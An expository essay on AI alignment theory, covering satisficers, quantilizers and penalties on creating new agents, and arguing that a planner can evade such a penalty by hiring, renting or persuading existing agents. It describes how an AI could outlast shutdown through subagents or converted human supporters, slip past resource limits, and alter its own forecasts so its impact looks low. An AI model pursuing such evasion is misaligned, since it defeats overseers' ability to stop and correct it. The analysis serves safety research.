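# Hired and recruited agents as a gap in penalties on creating new agents

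## What is an agent-creation penalty, and what is it meant to prevent?

An agent-creation penalty is a proposed safeguard for AI systems that choose plans. Designers would lower the score of any plan that creates a new agent, so that the system (the planner) has a reason to do its task itself instead of building another AI to do it. The idea comes from research on systems that pursue a goal without going to extremes. The penalty doesn't apply to agents that already exist, so a planner could still get its work done by employees, contractors, persuaded supporters or AI systems that someone else is running. How much this gap matters depends on the purpose of the penalty, which stems from the more basic difficulty of getting an AI system to stop once the job is done.

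### Painting one car pink

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the difficulty with an example in *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Someone asks an AI system to paint one car pink. A maximizer, a system that picks whatever scores highest on its goal, without limit, might fill galaxies with pink cars. A system with the property of mild optimization would paint the one car reasonably well and then stop.

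Capping the goal does not produce this property. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. The planner can never be certain that it has succeeded, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still outranks one with a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it very slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, a maximizer with the capped goal will do that. Taylor et al. (2016), in a survey of open problems in alignment, give the same case with paperclips, where a system told to make exactly 1,000 of them may spend every resource it can get on checking the count and its own sensors. They write that people want the system to "not try so hard", but that nobody yet had a clear way to measure optimization, which makes it hard to penalize too much of it.

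Mildness is different from low impact. A planner told to keep its impact low could still try very hard to reduce that impact to zero, and in trying that hard it would tend to exploit even a subtle flaw in the impact measure. Yudkowsky wants both properties, so that each covers for faults in the other.

### Why a threshold does not keep a planner mild

A more promising fix is the satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected value reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, a planner may settle for buying a can of paint and using it. But the rule accepts extreme plans as readily as modest ones. Taylor and colleagues imagine a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, and it would stop searching there because that strategy meets the requirement.

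Building a maximizer is another plan that meets a satisficer's threshold. In an invented example, painting the car by hand has a 0.97 chance of success, and writing and launching a program that maximizes the chance of a pink car has a 0.99999 chance. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 accepts either plan, and which one it adopts depends on the order in which it considers them.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the general argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He compared a world containing an agent that maximizes some quantity U with a world containing an otherwise identical agent that only satisfices U, meaning that it aims for a threshold level of U. Expected U is at least as high in the first world, because the maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected U and the satisficer sometimes takes another.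 The satisficer could therefore turn itself into a maximizer and leave it to the maximizer to reach the threshold. This is easier than carrying out its own strategy when that strategy is complicated and the transformation is simple.

Readers of the post objected that a satisficer already above its threshold gains nothing by becoming a maximizer. That is right, but the satisficer is indifferent between changing and staying, so its rule doesn't prevent the change. One commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its target. Sally, whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below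 her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it.

Some of the dispute depends on definitions. If Sally's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, she has no reason to rewrite herself, but then she is a maximizer of a capped goal, with the fault described above.

Designers could perhaps forbid a system from rewriting its own code, but some commenters saw that this would not be enough. A satisficer that cannot change its own code could still build a separate maximizer, which might keep working unsupervised long after the satisficer had everything it needed. An agent-creation penalty is meant to prevent this.

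### Approving one's own way of choosing

Yudkowsky describes the weakness with a pair of terms. A way of choosing is reflectively consistent if a system that uses it can approve building another system that chooses in the same way. It is reflectively stable, according to Arbital's *Reflective stability*, if the system will build only successors that think alike in that respect. A satisficer approves of building another satisficer, so it has the first property. It lacks the second, because it may approve of a maximizer too. A system that cares only about the number of paperclips is stable in its goal: offered a choice of successors, it builds others that care about paperclips. (Stability in this sense is no compliment, as the paperclip case makes plain.)

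Armstrong doubts that satisficers have even the weaker property. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), he notes that a satisficer will sometimes prefer becoming a maximizer to staying as it is. Sally's game show is an example, because she ends up half a paperclip short if she remains a satisficer.

A safety analysis of the planner may therefore not cover what the planner turns into or leaves behind. Arbital's *Other-izing*, on the search for a better rule than maximizing or satisficing, notes that a satisficer may put non-satisficing machinery into its surroundings even if it never modifies itself much. This machinery can be simpler than a whole artificial mind. Even a thermostat adds a little optimization, because it forces one part of the world to a particular temperature. There are many steps between a thermostat and a full subagent, which is an agent that acts for the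 planner's goal and that the planner usually built.

Limiting the planner's effort does not help much here. Yudkowsky compares such a planner to a very capable person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do things for them, because building it takes only a bounded amount of work. He does not want such a plan to count as mild, however little work it takes the first system. He leaves room for a planner to build another that is exactly as mild as itself, so he objects to the strength of what the planner builds, not to building in general.

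### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, the rule that Yudkowsky thought closest to stable mildness. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a trusted spread of plans that might weight each plan by how likely a person would be to adopt it. It ranks those plans by expected value, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its weight. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that the system imitates the base distribution when q equals 1, and comes to choose the best plan in the distribution as q shrinks toward zero.

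A made-up example shows how a quantilizer differs from a satisficer. Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely ways of getting a car painted, and the highest-ranked one is to build a maximizer. A maximizer picks that plan every time. A satisficer picks it whenever it comes up first in the search. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws at random from the best hundred plans, so it picks that plan one time in a hundred, ten times as often as the base distribution would. Taylor proved a limit of this kind for every plan. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will very likely be fine, but hard optimization could end up selecting only bad apples.

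A quantilizer should be less willing to build a stronger optimizer because, according to *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, maximizing is an extremely effective way to satisfice but not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If the base distribution gives a very low probability to handing the job to a maximizer, a quantilizer will tend to avoid it even when the maximizer would get better results. Arbital reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Quantilizing is the best policy for someone who fears an adversary with the power to make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, provided those outcomes were improbable to begin with. Steering hard toward any one unlikely result is unwise against such an adversary, so the quantilizer avoids narrowing down the future too much, and releasing a powerful optimizer into the environment would narrow it a great deal.

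Yudkowsky called this only incremental progress. If good long-run outcomes are currently improbable, a quantilizer will fall short of them. Taylor and colleagues saw the main problem as finding a base distribution that is safe to sample from but still has plans that solve the task in its top 1%. The experiments are small. Carey trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game) where the score given to the system differed from what the designer wanted. In all three, the quantilizers beat systems trained purely to maximize the score, which gamed it. They did clearly better than plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. None of these tasks gave the system the option of building another agent, so the results are evidence about gaming a score, and the claim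 about stronger optimizers remains a theoretical argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still includes satisficers and quantilizers among the approaches to limited optimization, but warns that the purest forms of such methods would reduce performance considerably.

### The penalty as a formula

An agent-creation penalty takes a more direct approach. It leaves the planner's rule of choice alone and puts a price on the particular move that worries people. As a schematic:

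score(plan) = value(plan) − λ × N(plan)

Here N(plan) is the number of agents that would exist if the planner carried out the plan but not if it did nothing (the null action). λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each such agent. There is no standard published formula for this kind of penalty, and this one is a reconstruction from related ideas.

With the earlier figures, a λ of 0.1 would leave painting the car by hand at 0.97 but lower building the maximizer from 0.99999 to 0.89999, below the satisficer's threshold of 0.95. With λ at 0.01, building the maximizer would score 0.98999 and still pass. The designer therefore has to set λ higher than the margin by which the highest-scoring agent-building plan exceeds the threshold, and may not know that margin in advance.

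The closest thing to a source for the penalty is a remark in Arbital about "daemons", optimizing processes that arise inside a system or in its surroundings. Yudkowsky wants the optimizing power of any daemons that a planner deliberately creates to count against the plan, so that the plan fails for optimizing too hard. His version measures the daemons' power, whereas the schematic version only counts agents and so penalizes creating a weak agent as much as creating a superintelligent one.

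Other related proposals take the form of requirements. A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A 2015 paper listed minimum conditions for corrigibility, including that the system must not create new incorrigible agents. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a later essay, argues that this condition should be dropped because designers can deal with successors better by changing the system's end goals. In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), Armstrong proposed that a proper satisficer would not effectively aid a maximizer with the same goal. Unlike the formula above, his wording covers help to a maximizer that is already running.

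The count N has two parts. One is an agent test, a rule for deciding which systems are agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a causal test, roughly that an agent would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. Armstrong's earlier *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015) tries a test aimed at powerful agents. It takes a snapshot of the world and looks for the piece that would be most valuable to know about, or to change, for someone trying to predict or control the future. Just after a superintelligent AI starts up, that piece is the AI. A sudden jump in importance from one place to another would then suggest that the AI had made a subagent. As one reader remarked, this is really a definition of powerful things, and it would miss a weak agent.

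The other part is the comparison with the null action, which comes from work on impact measures, penalties on how much a plan changes the world. Taylor and colleagues describe a version by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein in which the system predicts a few key features of the world under its plan and under a policy of doing nothing. The penalty grows with the distance between the two predictions. Applied to agents, the comparison keeps the planner from being penalized for everyone on Earth. The neighbors, the car's owner and the staff of the paint shop exist whether or not the planner acts, so they add nothing to the penalty.

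### Armstrong's subagent problem

Armstrong's posts from 2015 and 2016 give the fullest reasons for wanting some control of this kind. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), he wrote that installing an off switch is trivial and that designers can even motivate an AI to let people press it, but that switching off the AI achieves little if it has already made subagents to carry on its task. An AI with a motive to shut itself down has no reason to give its subagents the same motive.

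Other restrictions fail in the same way. A system told to achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles can spend those cycles creating a subagent that has the same aim and no such limit. A cap on energy fails likewise, and an AI confined to a sealed computer can stay there while it arranges for an unconfined copy. *Tackling the subagent problem* (Armstrong, 2016) adds the example of an order not to leave a certain region of space. Each restriction binds only the planner, which can pass its goal to something outside the restriction. Armstrong called building a powerful subagent with one's own goal "the ultimate convergent instrumental goal", meaning a step that would serve almost any final aim. If designers could prevent that step, many simpler controls that now look useless might work.

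Preventing an AI from creating subagents requires defining "subagent", which Armstrong thought almost impossible. He asked whether the term covered corporations, a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate, an idea spreading through the population, and, in passing, employees. The best definition he had found was a reactive intelligence that can plan, one that would, for example, respond to an approaching meteor by diverting it. But a planner penalized under that definition would build subagents that did not behave "reactively" as the designers had defined it.

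In his 2016 post, he warns more generally that an imperfect definition gives an AI an excuse to create a subagent that gets around the definition's limits. For example, designers might try to rule out subagents by requiring that the AI's influence vanish if the AI stops. The AI then has a motive to build powerful subagents that would carefully undo its earlier influence if anyone destroyed it. This would satisfy the rule but leave the subagents in place.

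Armstrong tried grading agency by the amount of information a system processes. In his example, a paperclip lies behind one of a hundred doors, opening any door seals the rest, and a loudspeaker will announce the right door after the AI has gone to sleep. If the AI programs a robot to open a random door, the robot succeeds 1% of the time. If the robot can listen to the announcement and act on it, it succeeds every time. The spread of outcomes therefore shows how much deciding the robot does. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without some further idea.

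Alex Mennen, commenting on the same post, suspected that stopping a superintelligence from creating subagents would be much harder than designing controls that give it no incentive to create them, and Armstrong agreed. Their doubt applies to the penalty too, because it covers only helpers that are identified by both the agent test and the comparison with the null action. If either one misses a helper, the planner isn't penalized for it.

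## Why does hiring or persuading an existing agent cost nothing under the penalty?

Suppose a planner wants a parcel taken across town. It could build a delivery robot that finds its own way, or it could pay a courier. Building the robot would incur the penalty because the robot would be a new agent. The courier is also an agent, and probably a more capable one, but hiring her incurs no penalty. The agent test readily classifies her as an agent, but the penalty is zero because of the comparison with the null action.

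### The courier passes the agent test

The causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed starts from the idea that an agent acts for reasons. A firm is an agent because it sets a price that it expects to bring in profit, and it would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and reduce the flow of water is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

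Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it heads right and 0.3 if it heads left, so it heads right. If an experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, the two chances swap, and the mouse starts heading left once it has learned this over repeated trials. It would also change direction if the ice made it slip more than half the time, because it would then have a better chance if it headed away from the square more likely to hold the cheese.

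To find out what the mouse is after, the experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese, perhaps by handing out cheese wherever the mouse ends up, and then varies the ice again. The mouse no longer has a reason to adjust, so it must have cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. With enough such experiments, and under some assumptions, Kenton and colleagues can work out which parts of a system are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

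A courier easily meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. If she hears that the bridge is closed, she takes another route, and if she hears that the customer has moved, she goes to the new address. They write that their method "reliably classifies humans as agents", because people usually change what they do when they learn that their actions will have different consequences, and it is easy to tell them about those consequences. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the same definition of agency for AI systems.

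The courier passes the test alone, but machines are less straightforward. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room gets cold. The thermostat fails the test because it doesn't adapt. Its designers would have made a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) the same way, because the training process adapts to a changed world but the finished policy, once frozen, generally does not. This is a problem for an agent-creation penalty, because a planner that trains a delivery robot and freezes its policy may have built something that fails the test on its own, and the process that created the robot includes the planner.

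The courier also passes an older test, based on compression. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system's behavior as the pursuit of a goal with describing it as a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs, and computes how probable it is that the system is an agent. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. A network that plays Go is much easier to describe as wanting to win than by listing its weights. In the paper's simulated grid, the test classified a triangle that went straight to a balloon as an agent, and one that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device. Kenton and colleagues object that the test looks only at what a system actually does, so it could count the rock in the pipe as an agent, and that it has nothing to compress when a system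 has only a couple of possible behaviors. Neither objection matters for the courier. "She is going to 12 Elm Street" predicts a morning of turns and stops far better than a list of reactions to traffic lights would.

### She exists under the null action too

Like the staff of the paint shop, the courier exists whether or not the planner acts. To work out N, the planner in effect lists the agents that exist if it carries out the plan and those that exist if it does nothing, then counts the agents that appear only on the first list. The courier is on both lists, even though she would be doing something else if the planner did nothing, so hiring her gives an N of 0. The robot is only on the first list, so building it gives an N of 1.

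A better test for agents can't change this. The courier adds to N only if she counts as an agent in the first world and doesn't count, or doesn't exist, in the second. If the test classifies her the same way in both worlds, she adds nothing to the penalty.

Choosing a different world for the comparison does not help either. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of impact measures, distinguishes three candidates: the world as it was when the system started, the world in which the system never acted, and the world in which it stops acting from now on. The courier exists in all three, provided she was born before the planner started. Using the starting state would also do some harm. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that this baseline penalizes changes the system did not cause, which gives the system a reason to interfere with others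 to prevent them. Under an agent-creation penalty, the planner would be penalized for every AI system that others launched after its own start, and could raise its score by preventing those launches.

Naiff and Goel come close to stating the gap. They discuss how a system can use a subagent to get around a limit on its own power, then add that the subagent is a symptom of something more general, since the system could instead "convince the human to do its bidding".

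*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a study of agents that accept a stop button, suggests a penalty with the same limitation. The agent would receive a negative reward whenever the world contains a subagent that nobody can stop and that was "originally created by the agent". The paper adds that designers would have to define both conditions with as few loopholes as possible. It also describes a hypothetical hobby club that the planner starts and subsidizes, where people meet to have fun and build petrol engines for the planner's cars. The planner did not create the members, so the penalty would not apply to them, whether or not the club itself counts as a subagent the planner created.

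The penalty covers only the creation of new agents, which follows how people have described the danger. Arbital's entry on mild optimization, for example, doesn't discuss a planner that hires an optimizer that is already running.

### Building, hiring or working alone

In a hypothetical example, a planner has to negotiate a supply contract. It can build an automated negotiator, hire twenty human brokers or do the work alone. The designers have set λ, the penalty per new agent, at 60.

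| Plan | Value | New agents (N) | Score with λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an automated negotiator | 100 | 1 | 40 |
| Hire twenty brokers | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Work alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Without the penalty, the planner would build the negotiator. The designers set the penalty at 60 so that building would score less than working alone. It does, but the planner now hires the brokers instead, which gives 10 points less value than building would without the penalty.

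No value of λ makes this planner do the work itself. Building falls behind hiring once λ passes 10, and behind working alone once λ passes 50. Hiring stays at 90 whatever λ is, so it ranks first for every λ above 10.

Some designers might accept that, because twenty human brokers could be much safer than one automated negotiator. But suppose another company already runs a negotiator identical to the one the planner would have built, and renting it lowers the score by 2 points. Renting then scores 98, so the planner picks it. The planner now has the kind of helper the designers wanted to discourage, but it incurs no penalty because another company was already running the negotiator.

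If the company starts a fresh copy for each customer, the copy is arguably a new agent, and N depends on how the designers count copies. New copies may also be hard to detect in practice. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that an agent could make subagents by calling copies of itself over the internet, or by training or programming another system, and that we lack methods for telling when an agent has done this. The penalty could therefore miss some helpers that the planner created, though better monitoring might fix that. Better monitoring would not change the penalty for the brokers, whose existence nobody disputes.

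Switching from building agents to hiring them follows a general pattern described in another Arbital entry, *Nearest unblocked strategy*. When designers dislike a plan X and add a penalty P to exclude it, the system moves to X′, the most similar plan that doesn't trigger P. According to the entry, we should expect this when a system searches for plans by their consequences, the range of possible plans is too rich for anyone to list every plan similar to X, and the system doesn't fully understand what the designers value. In tic-tac-toe, designers could forbid the center square and check every other square to be sure that none works almost like it, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to get someone else to do a job.

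The entry compares this with people who respond to a ban on a profitable practice by moving to the nearest legal alternative. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in language models trained on simulated regulations, which kept finding new loopholes after patches closed the old ones. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole more than they reduced the total number. The planner in the table only picks the highest of three scores, so it doesn't need to look for a loophole.

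### Three quick repairs

One possible fix is a stricter agent test, which could use a graded measure instead of a yes or no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, while one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum when there are only two options.

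Designers could count only agents above some threshold on this scale, but raising the threshold only shortens the lists of agents. If it is high enough to exclude couriers, hiring them still incurs no penalty, and the planner can also build machines without penalty as long as they are no more purposeful than a courier.

The measure does offer another possibility, because it depends on which goal one asks about. Before the planner hires her, the goal of getting this parcel to 12 Elm Street is no help in predicting where the courier goes. Afterwards it predicts her route very well, so the hire would show up as a rise in her score for that goal. A penalty on the rise would reach her. It would also be a different penalty, since it would measure how far a plan redirects agents who exist in both worlds instead of counting those who exist in only one. (It would have some oddities of its own. MacDermott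 and colleagues note that a system which consistently works against a goal can score as high as one that works for it, so the planner might pay for making an enemy.)

A second repair is to drop the comparison and penalize each plan for every agent in the world. The penalty then covers the courier and the brokers, along with about eight billion other people. With λ at 60, every plan loses the same amount, about 480 billion points, so the ranking doesn't change. Hiring is still 40 points ahead of working alone and 50 ahead of building.

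The total is not quite constant, because a plan can also reduce the number of agents, and this makes the repair worse than useless. If a planner builds the negotiator and gets a rival company's system shut down, its plan's score returns to 100 relative to the other plans, which is higher than the score for hiring. The death of one person would add the same 60 points. The original formula doesn't reward removing agents, because it counts only agents that the plan adds.

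The third repair is to penalize a plan for every agent it involves, new or existing. This finally penalizes plans that use the brokers, but it applies the same penalty per agent to almost every other plan. Buying a loaf of bread involves a baker, a driver and a shop assistant, so at λ = 60 it incurs a penalty of 180 points.

This can go badly in the contract example. Suppose every plan has to involve the one supplier on the other side, and doing nothing scores 0. Building then involves two agents and scores 100 − 2λ. Hiring involves twenty-one and scores 90 − 21λ. Working alone involves only the supplier and scores 50 − λ. At λ = 60 these scores are −20, −1,170 and −10, so the planner does nothing. At any λ below 50, the planner builds, because building involves one helper and hiring involves twenty. With these figures, again no λ makes the planner prefer to work alone.

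Naiff and Goel describe a common way to set such a weight, which is to start it so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system completes its task. They warn that there may be no range of weights that is both safe and effective. There is none here, because as λ falls, the first useful thing the planner does is build the negotiator.

The natural response is to penalize the plan only for agents it influences heavily, which would include the brokers but not the baker. That requires a measure of influence, which a count of agents cannot provide.

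### Employees, errands and converts

Armstrong had trouble defining "subagent", including in this case. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, he asked, "Is an employee or a seduced human a subagent?" and left the question open.

Gunnar Zarncke, a reader, offered something like an answer in a January 2016 comment on a later post by Armstrong. He was replying to a different point, Armstrong's remark that a sense of identity might not prevent a system from creating subagents. Zarncke agreed, writing that people have a sense of identity and still "create sub-agents all the time", by which he meant that they send others on errands, not that they have children. He granted that people sent on errands do an imperfect job, but thought an AI's subagents would be imperfect too. He added that a system needs some notion of identity to tell itself apart from everything else, and he saw no reason why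 that line could not be drawn to include its subagents.

The courier already existed, but in Zarncke's usage the planner creates her role as its subagent when it hires her, and that role ends when she hands over the parcel. If designers counted roles instead of people, hiring her would give an N of 1 and hiring the brokers an N of 20. Counting roles is an attractive way to close the gap, and it fits the ordinary sense in which a company creates jobs. But it runs into the bread problem again, because someone who orders a loaf for Saturday has, in a sense, sent the baker on an errand.

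Persuasion is harder to classify than pay. A planner might spend months talking to a warehouse manager, until she cares more about its project than about her job or her friends. The brokers would stop when the money stopped, but she would carry on without pay, even after someone switched the planner off. Armstrong worried about subagents because they, too, could carry on after the original agent was switched off.

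Whether a recruited person adds to N depends on what makes someone the same agent. If having the same body is enough, she exists with or without the plan, and the planner incurs no penalty. But if an agent is defined by its goals, an agent with her present goals exists only because of the plan, so N is 1. The causal test doesn't settle which definition to use. Kenton and colleagues remark that people may be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others.

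Their procedure also groups decisions into agents by the goals they serve. When they apply it to a human and a robot that share a single goal, it assigns all the decisions to one agent. They regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it. Until they do, the procedure would count a manager who had fully adopted the planner's goal as the same agent as the planner, so the list of agents would be one shorter than if the planner had left her alone.

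Counting by goals looks like the best of these options for discouraging conversion, but people's goals also change for innocent reasons. A student might take up chemistry because a planner taught a good lesson, and few designers would want to penalize that. They would need a threshold for how much change makes a new agent. Armstrong's warning about imperfect definitions applies to this threshold, because the planner could stop persuading just short of it.

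In the other difficult case, the planner pays an engineer to build the negotiator that it would have built itself. Hiring the engineer adds no penalty, but the negotiator exists under the plan and not under the null action, so N is 1 and the penalty is 60. The comparison with the null action, which exempts the courier, works well here because it doesn't depend on who builds the negotiator. A rule against subagents "originally created by the agent" would be weaker, since the planner could argue that the engineer created this one.

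The planner can still reduce the penalty fairly easily. If it gives the engineer money without instructions, and expects a 30% chance that she will build a negotiator, the expected penalty is only 0.3 × 60 = 18. If she was going to build it anyway in two years, and the planner's money lets her finish this month, the penalty depends on when the designers compare outcomes with and without the plan. If they compare them next month, the negotiator exists only under the plan and is penalized, but if they compare them in three years, it exists either way and adds no penalty.

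The designers also have to decide how far ahead to look. Naiff and Goel note that an impact measure needs a window long enough to include delayed effects, and a window that closes before the engineer finishes would miss the negotiator. But a very long window would include too much. In their example, someone who lifts a finger slightly alters the weather, which delays a conception by a few seconds, so that a different child is born. Over a century, almost any plan would lead to the births of a great many people who would not have existed under the null action, and N would include all of them.

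Naiff and Goel would count only effects that the system can predict. The penalty would then cover the negotiator that the planner ordered but not the children, whom no planner could foresee individually. It would also depend on the planner's own forecasts. Naiff and Goel warn that an impact penalty gives a system an incentive to change its model of the world so that it believes its impact is low. A planner could change its estimate of what the engineer will build for the same reason.

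## Does a quantilizer's own limit already cover hiring?

A quantilizer has a limit that doesn't depend on any penalty. It draws at random from the best fraction q of a trusted base distribution, so it can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, whether or not the plan creates an agent. If this limit restrained hiring enough, designers could perhaps leave the gap in the agent-creation penalty unfixed. In a single decision, the limit restrains harmful hiring quite well, but it hardly restrains hiring in general, and it weakens when the planner hires repeatedly.

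### Two guarantees

Suppose the base distribution gives a plan probability D. A quantilizer chooses that plan with a probability of at most D/q.

Carey proves this in a few lines. The quantilizer keeps only the best-ranked plans, whose probabilities add up to q, and multiplies those probabilities by 1/q so that they add up to 1. A plan well inside the best fraction then has probability D/q, a plan outside it has probability zero, and a plan on the boundary has a probability in between.

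The second guarantee concerns harm that the planner's score leaves out. Let each plan have a hidden cost, which can be any number from zero up. The expected cost is the sum, over all plans, of probability times cost. Since no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, the sum can't either:

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, as MIRI explains, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. Designers don't have to know which plans are costly or why, because the bound holds for every possible hidden cost at once. No other rule that satisfies this bound can achieve a higher expected score. If no plan may exceed 1/q times its base probability, a planner gets the highest expected score by giving the top plans their full allowance and the rest nothing,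 which is quantilizing.

Neither guarantee refers to agents. This is an advantage over the penalty, which can't be applied without a test for agents and a comparison with the null action.

### Hiring is too common to limit

In the contract example, building an automated negotiator is worth 100, hiring twenty brokers 90 and working alone 50. Suppose the base distribution is a model of what human managers do, and that they build 2% of the time, hire 18% of the time and work alone 80% of the time. (These figures are invented too.)

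With q = 0.1, the quantilizer selects from the top-ranked tenth of the probability. Building takes up 0.02 of that tenth and hiring the remaining 0.08, so dividing by 0.1 gives a 20% chance of building and an 80% chance of hiring. The first guarantee limits building to 0.02/0.1 = 20%. Its limit for hiring is 0.18/0.1 = 180%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%.

A quantilizer's limit doesn't constrain any plan whose base probability is at least q. Managers rarely build maximizers. If they did so once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000. But managers hire people all the time, and paying a broker isn't "bizarre", MIRI's word for the plans a quantilizer tends to avoid, under any reasonable model of human conduct.

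Adding the agent-creation penalty, at 60 points per new agent, lowers building to 40 and puts it last. What happens then depends on q.

| q | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | build 4%, hire 36%, alone 60% | hire 36%, alone 64% |
| 0.2 | build 10%, hire 90% | hire 90%, alone 10% |
| 0.1 | build 20%, hire 80% | hire 100% |
| 0.01 | build 100% | hire 100% |

When q is 0.2 or more, hiring already has all the probability it can get, so the penalty moves probability from building to working alone, as the designers wanted. That is a better result than with a maximizer, which always switches to hiring. When q is 0.18 or less, hiring can fill the whole best fraction, and the quantilizer behaves like the maximizer.

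The bottom row also shows that the limit protects against building only when building is rare compared with q. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer can choose a plan every time if managers adopt it 2% of the time. If the managers in the records launch AI agents every day, the limit would restrict building as little as it restricts hiring.

### Harmful hiring stays rare

Most hiring does no harm, so a limit that lets a planner hire freely might still be good enough. Suppose one hiring plan in a thousand is harmful, perhaps because the brokers bribe someone. Harmful hiring then has a base probability of 0.18 × 0.001 = 0.00018, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most 0.18% of the time.

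That figure is a worst case, in which bribery wins good contracts and the harmful plans rank above all the other hiring plans. If the harmful plans rank no higher than the rest, the quantilizer chooses one 0.08% of the time without the penalty and 0.1% of the time with it. The penalty can't push the rate above 0.18%, because it only changes the order of the plans, and the guarantee holds for any order. A maximizer has no such guarantee, and if a plan that involves bribery scores highest, it adopts that plan every time.

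For a single decision, the quantilizer's limit covers a case that the penalty misses entirely, and it does so without anyone having to define hiring or harm, or decide whether a converted warehouse manager counts as a new agent. However, the protection depends on how good the base distribution is, and the real rate of harm could exceed 0.18% in several ways.

The hidden cost in the second guarantee is the cost when the planner carries out the plan, which may differ from the cost when a manager did. Brokers might refuse to bribe anyone when they deal with a manager in person but be less careful when their instructions come from software. If one hiring plan in fifty is harmful when the planner adopts it, the base probability of harmful hiring is 0.0036 and the cap rises to 3.6%. The theorem still holds, but designers who took the rate of harm from the managers' records would calculate the wrong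 cap.

They also may not know the rate among managers. As Carey notes, a quantilizer in practice has only samples from the base distribution. If one hire in a thousand is harmful, a record of 1,000 hires has about a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones.

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) discusses where a base distribution might come from. A natural approach is to train a language model on human writing and prompt it to describe how a good person would do the task. The model may sometimes imitate a person who wrongly believes he is good. Jermyn also worries that a smaller q selects for unlikely plans, including those of an AI that is pretending to be a capable human. A planner that imitated such an AI might recruit people very differently from any manager. One reader replied that the trade-off in choosing q mattered less than the chance that the training data was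 unsafe. That seems right for hiring, because if bribery is common among the managers, the quantilizer can make it more common, even at a fairly large q.

### When some hires turn out better than expected

Carey restates the cost guarantee in terms of a plan's true value. Let k be the average amount by which the true value of plans in the base distribution falls short of their scores. If no plan's true value exceeds its score, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. In the contract example with q = 0.1 and no penalty, the expected score is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 90 = 92. If k is 0.5, then k/q is 5, and the expected true value is at least 92 − 5 = 87.

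Hiring often does good that a score leaves out, such as teaching a junior broker the trade or paying a wage that keeps a family in its home. These benefits weaken the guarantee. If a plan can be better than its score by up to c points, the guarantee falls by a further c × (1 − q)/q. With c at 10, that is another 90 points, and the planner is sure of only −3.

This happens because k is an average. Unusually good hires can offset the damage from bad ones, so the managers' record looks fine overall. A quantilizer may then make the damaging hires up to ten times as often as the managers did, and leave out the good hires that offset them. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

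How well the guarantee works for hiring therefore depends on the job. Twenty brokers negotiating one contract probably can't do much unexpected good or harm, but hiring a laboratory's research staff could turn out far better or far worse than any score indicates.

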